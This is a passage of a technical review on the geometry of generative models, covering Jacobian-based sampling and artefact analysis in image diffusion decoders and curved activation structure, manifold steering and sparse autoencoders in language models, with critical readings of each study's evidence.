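*Polarity Sampling* (2022), by the same researchers, raises the volume factor to a power ρ. With ρ = 0, the model samples as usual. Negative values favour the modes, where outputs are densest, and positive values favour the sparse regions, or anti-modes. With ρ = −1 in the example, 80% of the images come from the first region. According to *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), images from the modes are more typical and of higher quality, while those from the anti-modes are more diverse. The review also reports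 that the method improved some existing models to state-of-the-art performance.

Spreading samples evenly over the learned manifold is desirable only if all of it consists of good images, and the review acknowledges that MaGNET assumes a good fit to the data. Where a generator crosses a gap between clusters, the volume factor is large and the images are poor, so MaGNET would produce more of these poor images. Tanielian and colleagues reject samples with a large Jacobian to avoid them. A simpler alternative is to measure density directly. *Controlling the Fidelity and Diversity of Deep Generative Models via Pseudo Density* estimates how typical an image is from its nearest neighbours among real images, and uses this estimate to make a model's outputs more typical or more varied. This method needs real images, whereas the Jacobian methods need only the generator.

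### What the decoder's geometry responds to

Humayun and colleagues computed the three descriptors for Stable Diffusion's decoder on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Images with low local scaling tended to show the subject against a simple background, while those with high local scaling had busier backgrounds. Images with high local rank had more finely textured backgrounds.

They then damaged 10,000 photographs in 16 ways, at five levels of severity. Adding noise raised local scaling, while blurring and reducing the range of colours lowered it. They suggest that blur moves an image closer to the average of all images. A simpler description is that local scaling increases with the amount of fine detail, whether that detail is fur or noise. Noise and blur both make a photograph worse but move local scaling in opposite directions, so neither a high nor a low value reliably indicates poor quality.

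A test with generated codes supports the same conclusion. It covered the flat slice of latent space that contains the final codes for "a cat", "a dog" and "a fox". Between the three codes, the decoded images were legible, though some had artefacts. Farther out, the images broke up, yet local scaling was lower. A detector that flagged high local scaling would therefore pass the worst images in the slice. The missing term, log p(z), could explain this, because the denoising network would rarely produce codes that far out.

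The three descriptors together separated ordinary photographs, noisy photographs and chest X-rays into distinct clusters. This is a weak test, since X-rays have no colour and noise is easy to measure from pixels. Humayun and colleagues did not compare their descriptors with any image statistic, such as the strength of edges or the size of the compressed file. That comparison matters because local scaling seems to follow visual detail closely.

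### How much the singular values add

The decoder's full Jacobian would be too large to analyse for thousands of images, so Humayun and colleagues projected the decoder's output onto 120 fixed random directions and used the 120 singular values of the resulting smaller Jacobian. Replacing the random directions with ones chosen from the variation among 50,000 generated images made a negligible difference.

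This shortcut limits the local rank to 120, and during denoising the rank stayed between about 118.8 and 119.8. The 120 singular values must therefore have been almost equal, with a standard deviation of roughly 6% to 14% of their mean. Random projection tends to produce such similar values because each random direction averages over many of the decoder's output directions, some sensitive and some not. A local rank of 119 is therefore not evidence that an image can vary in 119 ways.

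Near-equal singular values also simplify local scaling, which becomes roughly 120 times the logarithm of their average. It then mostly measures the decoder's overall sensitivity, which is much easier to compute. Tanielian and colleagues estimated a GAN's overall sensitivity from ten slightly perturbed codes. *RB-LDC* (2026) backpropagates a random vector u through a decoder to get v = Jᵀu. Averaged over many random vectors, vvᵀ equals JᵀJ, so the average squared length of v equals the sum of the squared singular values. By comparison, computing local scaling and local rank for 1,000 images took 3,929 seconds on a TPU v3, or about four seconds per image. The local complexity count was faster, at 113 seconds for 1,000 images.

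### Diversity, preference and memorised prompts

Humayun and colleagues grouped 50,000 real and generated ImageNet images by local scaling to see how it relates to quality. They measured each group's diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. A set of ten images scores between 1, if they are identical, and 10, if they have nothing in common. Diversity rose with local scaling, then fell in the groups with the highest local scaling. A diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

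For generated images, the preference score rose slightly with local scaling, then dropped in the groups with the highest scaling, especially when classifier-free guidance was weak. The scores came from a model trained to predict human ratings. Humayun and colleagues caution that this model may be less reliable for real photographs, which showed a different trend. The small rise is weak evidence that local scaling can identify the better of two ordinary images, though very high values may be a useful warning of poor quality.

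They also followed the decoder's descriptors through 50 denoising steps for 100 memorised prompts and 100 ordinary captions. The averages differed clearly, with lower local scaling for the memorised prompts. They report only averages with confidence intervals, which do not show how well the descriptors would identify a single memorised prompt. The decoder never receives the prompt, so any difference must come from the codes. Images from memorised prompts took shape in fewer steps, which could account for part of the difference.

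Stronger guidance also lowered local scaling and local rank, but the paper states both that it raised local complexity and that it lowered it.

### Steering by local scaling

Changing local scaling during generation is a stronger test than a correlation. Changing it directly would require second derivatives of the decoder, so Humayun and colleagues trained a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which of five ranges of local scaling a noisy code belongs to. During denoising, they used the reward model's gradient to push the code towards higher or lower local scaling.

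Researchers generated 2,560 pictures of dogs in varied settings, then regenerated them with the same prompts and random seeds while steering towards higher local scaling. Diversity and predicted preference rose for most groups of images, with the largest gains where local scaling had been low. A reward model trained on 50,000 examples was enough to produce these gains. For each group, the published results use the steering strength that raised local scaling most.

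The images gained texture, contrast and background detail. Steering in the opposite direction blurred the backgrounds. The experiment shows that the reward model can control visual detail, and that the preference model often gives higher scores to images with more of it. It doesn't show that the decoder's geometry is needed. A reward model trained to predict edge strength or compressed file size would take much less computation to prepare, and might change the images in the same way.

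### Geometric Decoupling

In April 2026, Liang and colleagues applied related measurements to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They compared ordinary prompts with anomalous ones, such as a chicken with teeth, a melting chair or a flying penguin. They claim that the generator's bending normally helps to produce fine detail, but that anomalous prompts break this link, an effect they call "geometric decoupling".

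Their local complexity is the rotation rate of the leading direction, not a count of regions. At a code z, it is the average of

‖v₁(z) − v₁(z′)‖ / ‖z − z′‖

over nearby codes z′, where v₁ is the leading latent direction within a random subspace. The leading direction accounted for nearly 60% of the total squared stretching in that subspace, so it was usually distinct from the next one. To measure the detail it controls, they compute the image change Jv₁, apply a filter that responds to edges and texture, and take the variance of the result. They call this projected high-frequency energy, or projected detail for short.

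The table gives the rank correlation between local complexity and projected detail.

| Model and subject | Ordinary prompt | Anomalous prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, all subjects | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Chair; melting chair | 0.39 | −0.07 |
| Spoon; jelly-like spoon | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Cat; cat with large human-like eyes | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| FLUX.1, rabbit; rabbit with antlers | 0.52 | 0.38 |
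| FLUX.1, fish; fish with legs | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| FLUX.1, penguin; flying penguin | 0.47 | 0.18 |

The correlation fell for every subject, so mixing different subjects does not fully explain the overall drop. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between local scaling and projected detail fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. This correlation is strong partly because of how the two measures are calculated. The length of Jv₁ is the largest singular value, which also contributes to local scaling, so a more sensitive generator scores higher on both.

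Liang and colleagues aimed to keep the subject, composition and lighting the same within each pair of prompts, but their examples also differ in setting or style. The ordinary fish swims in a river, while the fish with legs walks across a desert. The ordinary penguin is underwater, while the other flies above mountains. The toothed chicken's prompt is for a scientific illustration, and the ordinary chicken's is for a photorealistic portrait. These differences could also change the correlation.

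### Reading the detection scores

Liang and colleagues then tried to detect the anomalous group, using 500 images of each kind from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Local scaling had an AUROC of 0.199 and local complexity had one of 0.427, both of which they list as failures. Dividing local complexity by projected detail gave an AUROC of 0.816, which they list as a success.

A score with an AUROC far below 0.5 still separates the groups, because reversing its sign turns 0.199 into 0.801. Local scaling alone therefore does almost as well as the ratio. The paper doesn't make clear which group counts as positive, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

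| Score | AUROC | If anomalous images are positive | If ordinary images are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local scaling | 0.199 | Lower for anomalous images | Higher for anomalous images |
| Local complexity | 0.427 | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Complexity divided by projected detail | 0.816 | Higher | Lower |

Each reading contradicts part of the paper. Liang and colleagues claim that local scaling and local complexity both rise sharply on anomalous prompts, which cannot be true if anomalous images are the positive class. If ordinary images are the positive class, local scaling does rise, but the ratio falls. Under the paper's explanation, the ratio should rise, because bending is "wasted" on something other than detail.

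The second reading fits the other measurements better. Median projected detail rose from 158.5 to 252.8 on anomalous prompts. If local complexity stayed about the same, that increase would lower the ratio by more than a third. Projected detail alone might then detect anomalous images, but the paper gives no AUROC for it.

It also gives no AUROC for any simple image statistic, although it reports medians for some. The variance of edges in the finished images hardly changed, with medians of 0.0120 and 0.0131. The share of edge strength in the strongest 5% of pixels fell from 0.530 to 0.493, so fine detail was spread more evenly. These medians don't show whether either statistic could match the geometric scores on individual images.

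### Anomalous prompts and failed images

A model that draws a chicken with teeth has succeeded if the prompt asked for one. Liang and colleagues define the two groups by their prompts and say the detector needs no human annotation. Their discussion refers to "confirmed" hallucinations selected by random seed, and they acknowledge that the model sometimes ignores an impossible request and draws a normal scene. They say the geometry remains stable in those cases, and conclude that their method detects actual structural failures. The AUROC does not test that conclusion, because it compares groups of prompts, and a language model could probably tell those groups apart from the text alone.

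A test of failure detection would have people identify the malformed images among many generated from the same prompt. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) comes closer to this by comparing marked artefact regions with the rest of the image. It looks for abrupt changes in the network's internal features between consecutive denoising steps, measured against a running average. This method requires no Jacobian, so it would be a useful baseline for geometric detectors.

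Liang and colleagues also present heat maps that, according to their appendix, show how strongly each part of the output responds to the code. They present the chicken's beak and the penguin's wings, which stand out in these maps, as places of extreme curvature. But an area can respond strongly without being curved, and the maps don't show how fast the leading direction rotates, which is what curvature means here.

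Their interpolation experiment provides more direct evidence of instability. They followed the same circular arcs between pairs of noise codes under ordinary and anomalous prompts. The paths through the space of final codes were 18% longer under anomalous prompts, although their endpoints were only about 4% farther apart. The evidence for sudden jumps was weaker, since the anomalous prompt produced the bigger maximum step in only 57% of pairs.

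To investigate causation, Liang and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 with its Turbo version, which developers had trained to generate images in fewer steps through a process called distillation. The correlation between local complexity and projected detail fell by 80% on anomalous prompts in the base model and by 54% in Turbo. They argue that training would not change an artefact. But distillation changes many properties of a model, including the look of its images, and any of them could affect the correlation. They also did not measure whether Turbo produced fewer malformed images, and they acknowledge that definitive proof would require retraining with explicit limits on curvature.

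### Artefacts that the decoder amplifies

Decoder geometry is more clearly connected to failure when the decoder turns small errors in a code into large errors in the image. If the denoising network's output differs from the ideal code by a small error e, the image changes by approximately Je, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. *Information Is Not Implementation* points out that how much such an error matters therefore depends on the decoder and the sampler, not only on how well the denoising network has learned. A decoder trained only on clean codes has never been trained on codes with these errors.

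*Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* tested this in a simulation with 128 latent dimensions by training a small diffusion model and varying how strongly the decoder responded to directions leading off the data manifold. Greater sensitivity caused severe errors in the output. For real images, the researchers fine-tuned the decoder to tolerate disturbed codes and smoothed the generated codes with controlled noise.

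A related mechanism can produce blob artefacts, which are localised distortions in images restored by a diffusion model. *Measurement-Consistent Langevin Corrector for Stabilizing Latent Diffusion Inverse Problem Solvers* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that use Stable Diffusion 1.5 to sharpen or complete damaged photographs. At each step, the program compares the decoded image with the damaged original and backpropagates the error through the decoder. If g is the gradient of the error with respect to the image and J is the decoder's Jacobian, the gradient with respect to the latent code is Jᵀg, so the largest corrections are made along the directions to which the decoder is most sensitive.

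Lee and colleagues found that the blobs appeared where small patches of the code had extreme values, and that these patches coincided with areas that the decoder's Jacobian amplified. When they inserted an extreme 3 × 3 patch into the centre of a code, the Jacobian amplified the surrounding area. This suggests a feedback loop in which an extreme patch receives larger corrections, which can make it more extreme at the next step.

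Inserting the patch provides better evidence than a correlation, though Lee and colleagues show the effect only in selected figures. Their experiment also concerns restoration, which backpropagates through the decoder, unlike ordinary generation. The same extreme patches appear when Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes undamaged photographs, but not in the examples from SDXL, so a different autoencoder may avoid the problem.

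*PixSDS* (2026) examines a method that uses a diffusion model to optimise an image or a 3D scene, and also traces artefacts to the autoencoder. Optimising an image through the encoder without a diffusion model produced similar structured noise.

The Jacobian helps explain how blobs grow, but it may not be needed to find them. Since the patches have values outside the code's usual range, a check on the code itself could detect them. Lee and colleagues' remedy also works without analysing the decoder's singular values. At regular intervals during sampling, just after a correction, it moves the code back towards values that are likely under the diffusion model, while avoiding the direction that would most change the match to the damaged photograph. For one restoration program, this lowered FID on small sections of deblurred faces from 90.5 to 59.1, although it did not remove every blob.

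## Curved structure in language model activations

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It has no latent code to sample, so researchers treat an internal layer as the latent space. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B) that every layer reads and updates. The list at a chosen layer is the activation, h. The remaining layers act as the generator by mapping h to a distribution over next tokens, although this distribution also depends on earlier tokens in the prompt.

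Activations come from text, and no fixed prior such as a Gaussian specifies which ones are typical. Researchers have to estimate this from a sample of prompts, and a point between two observed activations may not correspond to any text. Changes in the output are easier to measure than with images, because there are standard distances between probability distributions. One is the Hellinger distance,

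d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2,

where √p takes the square root of each probability. Pulling it back to the activations gives the Fisher–Rao pullback metric, up to a constant factor. If the output is a distribution over the seven days of the week and a catch-all "other", this metric has rank at most 7. At least 4,089 of the 4,096 activation directions then have no first-order effect on the output.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs. The usual method, linear steering, replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is often the difference between the average activations for two groups of prompts and α sets the strength. This treats activation space as flat, so that a direction has the same meaning everywhere.

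### Ordered concepts along curves

For some concepts, average activations lie along a curve rather than a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages formed a loop in calendar order, as earlier work had found, and so did the averages for the twelve months. Letters and ages formed open curves. "Curved" here means bending within activation space, since a one-dimensional curve has no intrinsic curvature.

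The curvature could matter for steering. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is close to the centre, so an activation there resembles no day in particular. It is 0.81 from both Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.22 from Saturday. The midpoint of the shorter arc from Monday to Thursday is 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday and 2 from Saturday.

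### How a model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026), from Anthropic, is the most detailed study of such a curve. It examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to learn how long each token is and keep a running count of characters. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

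Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear fit still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit does not show that the model stores a quantity along a straight line.

Two interventions tested whether the model uses these dimensions. Removing them from one early layer had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the second test, the researchers took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count c:

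h − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

Making this swap within the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model inserted a line break. However, the swap would work equally well if the averages lay on a straight line, so it shows where the count is stored but doesn't show that the curve matters.

The curved shape helps the model compare the character count with the line width. Attention heads, the parts of the model that compare tokens, do this by taking inner products. If the count i and the width w were stored along single directions, their inner product would be proportional to i × w, which does not peak at any particular difference between them. If both lie on circles, at angles θ_i and θ_w proportional to i and w, a head can rotate one circle by a fixed angle δ. The inner product is then cos(θ_w − θ_i − δ), which is largest when a particular number of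 characters remains. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the count curves in this way, each with a different offset. Together, these heads estimate the remaining space. The model stores this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in publicly available models. The best linear fit for the count had an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. The models with strong fits also had smoother curves. Training data seemed to matter more than size, since GPT-2-XL predicted 20% of line breaks correctly and the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%. T-Tech ran no interventions, and the smooth curves alone are weak evidence of a counting mechanism, because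 PCA tends to produce them whenever only neighbouring counts have similar activations.

### Straight and curved paths between answers

Wurgaft and colleagues compare three ways to move between two average activations, each of which corresponds to a metric on activation space:

- **Linear steering** uses the identity matrix, so the shortest path is a straight line.
- **Manifold steering** uses a metric that makes movement expensive where activations are rare. In practice, the researchers fit a smooth curve through the averages and follow it.
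- **Pullback steering** measures a step by how much it changes the output distribution. The researchers choose a path through the distributions that the model normally produces, then search for activations that reproduce it.

They tested the methods at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each pair of answers, they inserted 50 activations along the path into 16 prompts and recorded the outputs. To measure how natural these were, they fitted a second curve through the model's average output distributions and calculated the distance from each steered output to the nearest point q on it:

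−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ).

By this measure, an even split between two days is 0.35 away from certainty about either one. The average along a path is called its energy, and lower is better.

The table's first two columns show the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The last two show how well the pullback path and a straight line match the curve of observed activations, measured by R².

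| Task | Distance along curve | Straight-line distance | Energy, manifold | Energy, linear | Match, pullback | Match, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Manifold steering lowered the energy by a factor of about 2.8 on average. It moved probability through the answers in order, from Monday to Tuesday and so on. Linear steering made probability jump between answers that were not neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any day.

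Part of the curved path's advantage over the straight path follows from its design. The fitted curve passes through the average activation for each intermediate answer, and inserting the average for Tuesday should make the model answer "Tuesday". The straight path uses no information about the days in between. Joining the same averages with straight segments would be a useful baseline, because it would separate the benefit of knowing the intermediate answers from the benefit of a smooth curve. Both paths start and end at the same activations, so the choice between them matters only for intermediate results.

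The pullback result is harder to dismiss, because the search used only the desired outputs and still found activations that lay closer to the observed curve than a straight line did. The match was far from complete, especially for ages.

Wurgaft and colleagues found similar patterns when the model learned an arrangement from the prompt. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model a random walk between neighbouring points. Moving along one axis of the fitted surface changed the predicted position along that axis and barely changed it along the other. In a small video model of a car on a hill, manifold steering moved the car smoothly, while linear steering blurred it. Distances along the activation and output curves correlated at 0.99 there too. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers calculated the car's "output distribution" from distances between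 activations.

### Keeping other properties fixed

Steering can also change a property it was meant to leave fixed. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution's mean and standard deviation. Activations for means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, lay along a curve, and those for different standard deviations lay along another.

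The researchers then tried to move the mean of the model's predictions from 300 to 500. A straight step towards the average activation for 700 shifted the mean but made the predictions much more spread out. Following the curve kept the spread closer to 100. Another method, which follows changes in the directions that best identify each mean, also preserved the spread, but only between about 300 and 500. The researchers plotted the results but gave no overall score, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with that on weekdays.

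Sarfati and colleagues attribute the widening to the straight path leaving the curve, but this does not explain why the activations curve in the first place. They steer at the last layer, after which only a normalisation step and a linear map produce the log-probabilities. If the predictions were exact normal distributions, averaging the log-probabilities for means of 300 and 700 would give

−[(x − 500)² + 200²] / (2 · 100²) + constant,

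which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation of 100. Straight steering would then work perfectly, apart from the effect of the normalisation. The widening must come from that step or from differences between the model's predictions and true normal distributions, probably in the tails, where one endpoint assigns very little probability to numbers that the other considers likely.

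### Steering without labelled answers

Manifold steering requires the researcher to know the answer to every prompt and the order of the answers. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* needs neither, though the researcher still has to supply the list of possible answers, such as the seven days of the week. It trains a small encoder so that distances between encoded activations match Hellinger distances between the model's output distributions, then finds shortest paths under the encoder's pullback metric.

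The paper compares its method with linear steering and a re-run of the labelled curve on the same four tasks. The last two columns give the probability of the target answer at the end of the path, which was the same for linear steering and the labelled curve.

| Task | Energy, linear | Energy, labelled curve | Energy, learned metric | Target probability, linear and labelled | Target probability, learned metric |
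|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 0.049 | 0.202 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 0.128 | 0.467 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 0.138 | 0.785 |

The learned metric gave more natural paths for weekdays and months but less natural ones for letters and ages. The labelled curve did about as well as a straight line, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues report a 2.8-fold gain. This is not a clean failure to replicate, because neither baseline steered the model effectively. On weekdays, only 29% of the baselines' paths ended with the target as the most likely answer. Energy is also a poor measure when steering is ineffective, since a path that barely changes the output can score well by staying close to the natural distribution it started from.

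The methods also differed in how much of the activation they changed. The two baselines replaced only the part within a 64-dimensional subspace, while the learned metric replaced all 4,096 numbers. When the researchers confined their encoder to the same 64 dimensions, none of the 22 versions they tested steered the model. The paper leaves the obvious control, a straight path that replaces the whole activation, to future work.

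That control matters because of a result from the weekday experiment, where the researchers also computed the pullback metric exactly by differentiating through the layers above the steered one. The paths from the exact and learned metrics differed by only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints and had identical scores. The paper concludes that the encoder is a good substitute for the exact metric. But both searches start from a straight line, so the paths may instead match because neither moved far from it. If so, the gain would come from replacing the whole activation, and the geometry would add little.

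### Behaviours and personality traits

Days and numbers have a known order, which makes it easy to fit a curve and check the result. Developers are more likely to want to steer traits such as honesty or rudeness, which have no agreed scale. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such concepts in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini.

Their method adds products of the activation's entries as extra coordinates and applies PCA to the enlarged space. It uses kernel PCA, which avoids computing the products explicitly. A straight step in the new coordinates corresponds to a curved step in the original space. After a step, the method maps the result approximately back to the original space and restores the part of the activation that the new coordinates do not capture.

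For the first four concepts in the table, the score is the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the matching answer to a two-option question. For the other four, the score is the increase in a language model's rating of the trait, out of 100. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction from people.

| Concept | Llama, curved | Llama, linear | Phi, curved | Phi, linear |
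|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigible | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering did better than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on two-option questions. On traits in free text, it did better in three, worse in four and equally well in one. Its advantage does not clearly extend to open-ended writing, and in Llama the linear method made answers far ruder and funnier. The largest gain, for corrigibility in Phi, needs checking because a different layer or strength might have produced a stronger linear baseline. Linear steering barely affected Phi's choices in any of the four comparisons, yet it raised the trait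 ratings by 61 to 90 points.

Raval and colleagues argue that activation space is curved because geodesics are often much longer than straight lines. They compress the activations with an ensemble of VAEs and divide the geodesic distance between two codes by their straight-line latent distance. This ratio depends on the choice of latent coordinates, so a ratio above 1 is not evidence against linear steering. For example, a decoder that multiplies every code by 3 has a ratio of 3 everywhere, even though its surface is flat. In more direct tests on artificial data, they placed two groups of points on spheres of different sizes and found that linear steering pushed points off the surface when the sphere was small and strongly curved.

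### Curvature and sparse autoencoders

Curvature also affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are commonly used to interpret activations. An SAE rebuilds each activation from a large dictionary of fixed directions, called features, using only a few at a time. In the counting study, ten features covered the curve, each active over its own range of counts. Blending two or three neighbouring features reproduced the 150 averages closely, with slight kinks. Splitting one continuous quantity into ten features makes the mechanism harder to recognise.

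A flat approximation to a curved surface works only over short distances. On a circle of radius 1, a tangent line misses by about 0.005 at a distance of 0.1 and by 0.02 at 0.2. An SAE might therefore need more features where the activations curve more sharply. Researchers at OpenAI had described its error by the formula

L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k),

where n is the number of features in the dictionary, k is the number active at once, and B is the error that remains however large the dictionary becomes. At one layer of GPT-4, α was 0.181 with 50 active features, so a dictionary four times as large would reduce the first term by 22%.

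In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 published SAEs to estimate α at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, and measured the geometry of the activations on separate text. In the larger model, a single measure of curvature, based on how far small neighbourhoods depart from a flat surface, explained 93% of the variation in α between layers, or 87% when they predicted each layer from the others. Larger dictionaries generally helped less at layers with higher curvature.

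A simpler explanation is that both quantities change with depth. To test this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their values of α. Predictions from curvature and intrinsic dimension together had an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other, higher than any curve fitted to depth alone. The geometry therefore contains information about a layer beyond its position in the network.

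Curvature and dimension rise and fall together in the Gemma models, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds where the two varied independently. On manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly larger dictionaries reduced the error, while curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in error at the largest dictionary size, and dimension explained 23%. Flat manifolds gave almost no error, as expected, since 32 active features are more than enough to span a flat surface of at most 16 dimensions.

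The figures for real models are less certain. Only two dictionary sizes were available at every layer, so most estimates of α come from the slope between two points. The published SAEs of different sizes also had different training budgets. The permanent error B could be estimated at only six layers, where it rose with curvature and dimension. Another useful baseline would be how quickly variance falls across each layer's principal components, which is easier to measure than curvature.

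Zaher and colleagues measure both curvature and SAE error using ordinary distance between activations. This makes the comparison consistent, but it gives equal weight to directions that strongly affect the next token and directions that hardly affect it. They suggest training SAEs with a loss based on the pullback metric, which would mainly penalize errors that change the model's predictions.
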